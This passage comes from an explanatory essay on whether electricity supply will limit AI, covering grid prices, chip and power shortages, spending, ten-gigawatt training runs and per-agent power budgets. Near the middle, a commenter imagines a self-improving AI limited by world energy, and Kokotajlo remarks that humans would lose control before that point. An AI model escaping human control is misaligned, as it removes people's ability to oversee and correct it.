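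Some of the anger is about electricity bills. When a utility builds plants and lines for a data centre and spreads the cost over all its customers, households and small businesses pay part of it. It is unclear whether this has happened on a large scale. Ostrovsky cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study finding that American states where electricity use grew tended to have lower average prices, probably because utilities could spread the fixed cost of the grid over more sales. Yet in the first quarter of 2026 wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher than a year earlier, and the market's independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Other observers blame the grid operator's inflated forecasts of demand. Texas also had many new data centres, but its prices depend less on forecasts and rose much less.

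A cheaper way to find capacity is to use the plants and lines that utilities need only for the few hours a year when demand peaks. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that American grids could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres partly shut down at those peaks, cutting their yearly energy use by 0.25%, the equivalent of switching off completely for about 22 hours. In Epoch's model, 0.25% of a gigawatt data centre's annual cost is about $21 million, very little compared with the cost of waiting. The obstacle is technical, because training needs steady power and a cut in one place can leave thousands of other chips idle. Ostrovsky adds that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

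### Power or chips

The people who run AI companies disagree about what they are shortest of, and most of them have a stake in the answer.

In November 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that his problem was no longer a shortage of chips but a shortage of buildings with power, and that he had chips in stock he could not plug in. This is strong evidence, since a company has no reason to store such expensive equipment if it has somewhere to run it. His claim also gave investors an explanation for why Microsoft's cloud business wasn't growing faster. A month earlier, OpenAI had written to the White House that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51, and urged the country to build 100 gigawatts a year. OpenAI was also asking for tax credits and faster permits, so it had an interest in describing the shortage as severe.

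Besides these statements, there are practical reasons to think that power will limit AI. A company can pay to get transformers and turbines sooner, but that leaves fewer for other buyers. Factories to make more of them take years to build, and manufacturers are wary of expanding because earlier booms left them with too much capacity. New power lines need permits from governments that answer to voters, most of whom now oppose having a data centre nearby. American electricity demand has hardly grown in decades, so utilities have little recent practice at building quickly. On this view, the 100 gigawatts that the trend implies by 2030 will arrive late even if every company involved is willing to pay.

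But Ostrovsky, whose employer Epoch AI sells neither power nor chips, expects that American supply will "probably" keep up. American generation stayed flat because demand did, and electricity prices have hardly changed since the early 2000s after adjusting for inflation, so the lack of growth does not prove that the country can't build more capacity. Colossus 1 suggests that determined companies can find power within months, but it is a weak guide to the whole country, because adding 80 gigawatts by the end of 2030 would take about 570 projects of that size, or one every three days.

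Chips may also run short before power does. When Cannell and Byrnes argued about this in 2023, both thought the world would run out of GPUs long before it ran out of electricity for them. Cannell put production at a few hundred thousand high-end GPUs a year. Output has since grown enormously. Epoch's figure of 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 implies about 12 gigawatts of chips, or about 12 million one-kilowatt chips. But C. C. Wei, chief executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, told investors in January 2026 that cloud companies had planned their power supply years ahead and that TSMC's chips were their bottleneck. SK Hynix, a leading maker of the memory that AI chips need, said in October 2025 that it had already sold all its 2026 output. Both companies benefit if investors believe chips are scarce. TSMC in particular has to justify new factories,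 whose output would be worth little if customers could not power it.

These accounts may all be true, since they describe different companies at different times. A firm that signed power contracts early runs out of chips, while one that ordered chips early runs out of places to put them. Each shortage encourages suppliers to produce more, but chip makers and turbine makers take years to respond, so the tighter limit can change from one year to the next.

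Money is a third possible limit. Gillin cites an estimate by the financial firm Fitch that the five biggest cloud companies will spend $750 billion on data centres in 2026, three-quarters of it on AI. At $30 billion per gigawatt, the AI share would buy almost 19 gigawatts a year. At that rate, adding 80 gigawatts would take a little over four years, so the companies are already spending at about the rate needed to reach 100 gigawatts by 2030. But Epoch AI reports that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point the companies must borrow or draw on savings, and lenders might stop funding the expansion before the electricity supply limits it.

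Events unrelated to AI can also disrupt fuel supplies. In April 2026 Josh You of Epoch AI judged that the war in Iran and a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil and gas passes, probably wouldn't derail the building of AI data centres but could slow their expansion and disrupt investment from the Gulf states.

### Training runs of ten gigawatts

Training is the hardest part of AI to supply with electricity because it concentrates demand. Ostrovsky estimates that the power needed to train a leading model could reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade if it keeps doubling every year, which implies about 0.3 gigawatts in 2025. The largest power station in the United States can generate about 7 gigawatts, so no single plant in the country could supply a 10-gigawatt training run.

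The energy used by a training run is modest by national standards. A run that drew 10 gigawatts for three months would use about 22 terawatt-hours, 70 times as much as the final run of Grok 4 but less than 0.1% of the electricity the world generates in a year. The difficulty is delivering 10 gigawatts to one site.

Developers could avoid the limit on single power plants by using data parallelism across several data centres, which would exchange gradients over fibre-optic cables. Ten sites of 1 gigawatt would each be about the size of the largest that exist today. Ostrovsky therefore thinks the limit is unlikely to deter AI companies. But distance delays every exchange, and the chips would have to wait. Developers can exchange gradients less often, but the copies of the model diverge between exchanges and may learn less from the same amount of text.

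A ten-gigawatt training run looks feasible by 2030 if several large sites open on time. A developer might not be able to afford to use them all for one model, though, since the same chips could earn money answering customers' queries.

### How many agents the world's power could run

Beyond 2030, Cannell's remaining argument is that the world's electricity puts a ceiling on the number of human-level AI systems. He took Byrnes's inefficient machine, which draws 20 kilowatts, and divided the world's power by it:

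5 trillion watts ÷ 20,000 watts = 250 million agents.

He described 5 trillion watts as more than the world produces, which is true of electricity. If 485 terawatt-hours is 1.5% of the world's electricity, the total is about 32,000 terawatt-hours a year, or an average of 3.7 trillion watts. All energy, including fuel burned for transport and heat, comes to about 20 trillion watts.

Whether electricity limits the development of AI depends almost entirely on how much power an agent needs. *Brain Efficiency* suggests an agent will need about 1 kilowatt in the near term and eventually 10 watts, with chips that work more like brains.

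| Power per agent | Agents on AI's 30 gigawatts (end of 2025) | Agents on all the world's electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kilowatts | 1.5 million | 185 million |
| 1 kilowatt | 30 million | 3.7 billion |
| 10 watts | 3 billion | 370 billion |

The essay says that at 1 kilowatt or less per agent, the world could support "billions" of such agents without a dramatic increase in power production. At 1 kilowatt that is too optimistic, because one billion agents would need 1,000 gigawatts, more than a quarter of the world's electricity. With the 10-watt machine, though, a billion agents would need only 10 gigawatts, as much as Ostrovsky's largest training run in 2030.

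These numbers are based on the assumption that each agent thinks at about human speed, so a machine that thought ten times as fast would probably use about ten times the power. They also don't account for generating more electricity. Byrnes thought that making enough solar panels would be far easier than making enough chips.

A commenter on the essay argued that if extra intelligence always takes extra power, an AI that improved itself quickly would stall at about a billion human-brain equivalents until it could expand the world's energy supply. At that level it would be about as capable as human civilisation but better coordinated. Kokotajlo thought that humans would have lost control long before that point. He also objected to measuring ability in brain equivalents, since the staff of SpaceX use about as many calories as the same number of schoolchildren, who could not build a rocket. His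 comparison shows why a ceiling on the number of agents is a poor guide to what they could do. The ceiling would still matter if companies tried to replace a large part of the human workforce with 20-kilowatt machines.

### Why an animal's budget is tighter

Kokotajlo argues more broadly that an engineer need not match the brain's efficiency. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, he argues that evolution tends to produce efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would work nearly as well, so the brain's efficiency is almost no evidence that AI will be hard to build. A commenter, Vaniver, applied the same idea to energy. Birds fly farther per calorie than planes, but fuel is easy to buy, and a plane gets a passenger from New York to London much sooner. Brains, he wrote, evolved when calories were scarce and cooling was difficult, while he could run a graphics card at 200 watts and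 let the heat into his room for almost nothing.

Cooling limits data centres as well as brains, so it is less of a difference between them than it might seem. Cannell pointed out that doubling the width of a three-dimensional computer gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface through which to lose heat. Engineers get round this by keeping chips flat, spreading them over large buildings and piping the heat away, whereas a brain has to fit in a skull that an animal can carry.

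Wasting energy also has different consequences for brains and data centres. A person whose brain used twice as much energy for the same thoughts would need about 20% more food, and our ancestors had limited time to gather it. A data centre that used twice as much electricity for the same computing would cost its owner about 7% more, or about 14% more if it also needed twice as much power equipment. The owner can raise the extra money from customers or lenders.

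This holds only while the owner can get more power. If a company has a gigawatt and cannot get another, the amount of computing it can do depends on how much it gets from each joule. A hungry animal is limited in the same way. Replacing H100s with B200s would then give the company nearly 60% more computing from the same connection, so it would have reason to pay far more for efficiency than its electricity bill alone would justify. The company's shortage lasts a few years, until a new power line or turbine arrives, whereas the animal's lasts all its life. The animal's species can escape only by evolving a better diet or a body that uses less energy.

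Byrnes argued that if someone could grow brains in a warehouse, with machines to feed them and liquid at 1 °C to cool them, each could be much larger than any our ancestors could have carried across the savannah. Cannell objected that such brains would take too long to train, but he didn't dispute that they could be large. An animal's brain size is tightly limited because its body has to feed, carry and cool the brain.

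AI faces a similar limit when it has to move around, and Cannell considers energy efficiency extremely important for robots. A 2-kilowatt-hour battery weighs roughly 10 kilograms. If none of its energy went to moving the robot, it could power a 1-kilowatt computer for two hours or a 20-watt brain for four days. A robot can use a data centre for most of its computation and communicate by radio, but it then depends on a good connection, and its onboard computer must still make any decision that cannot wait for a reply.
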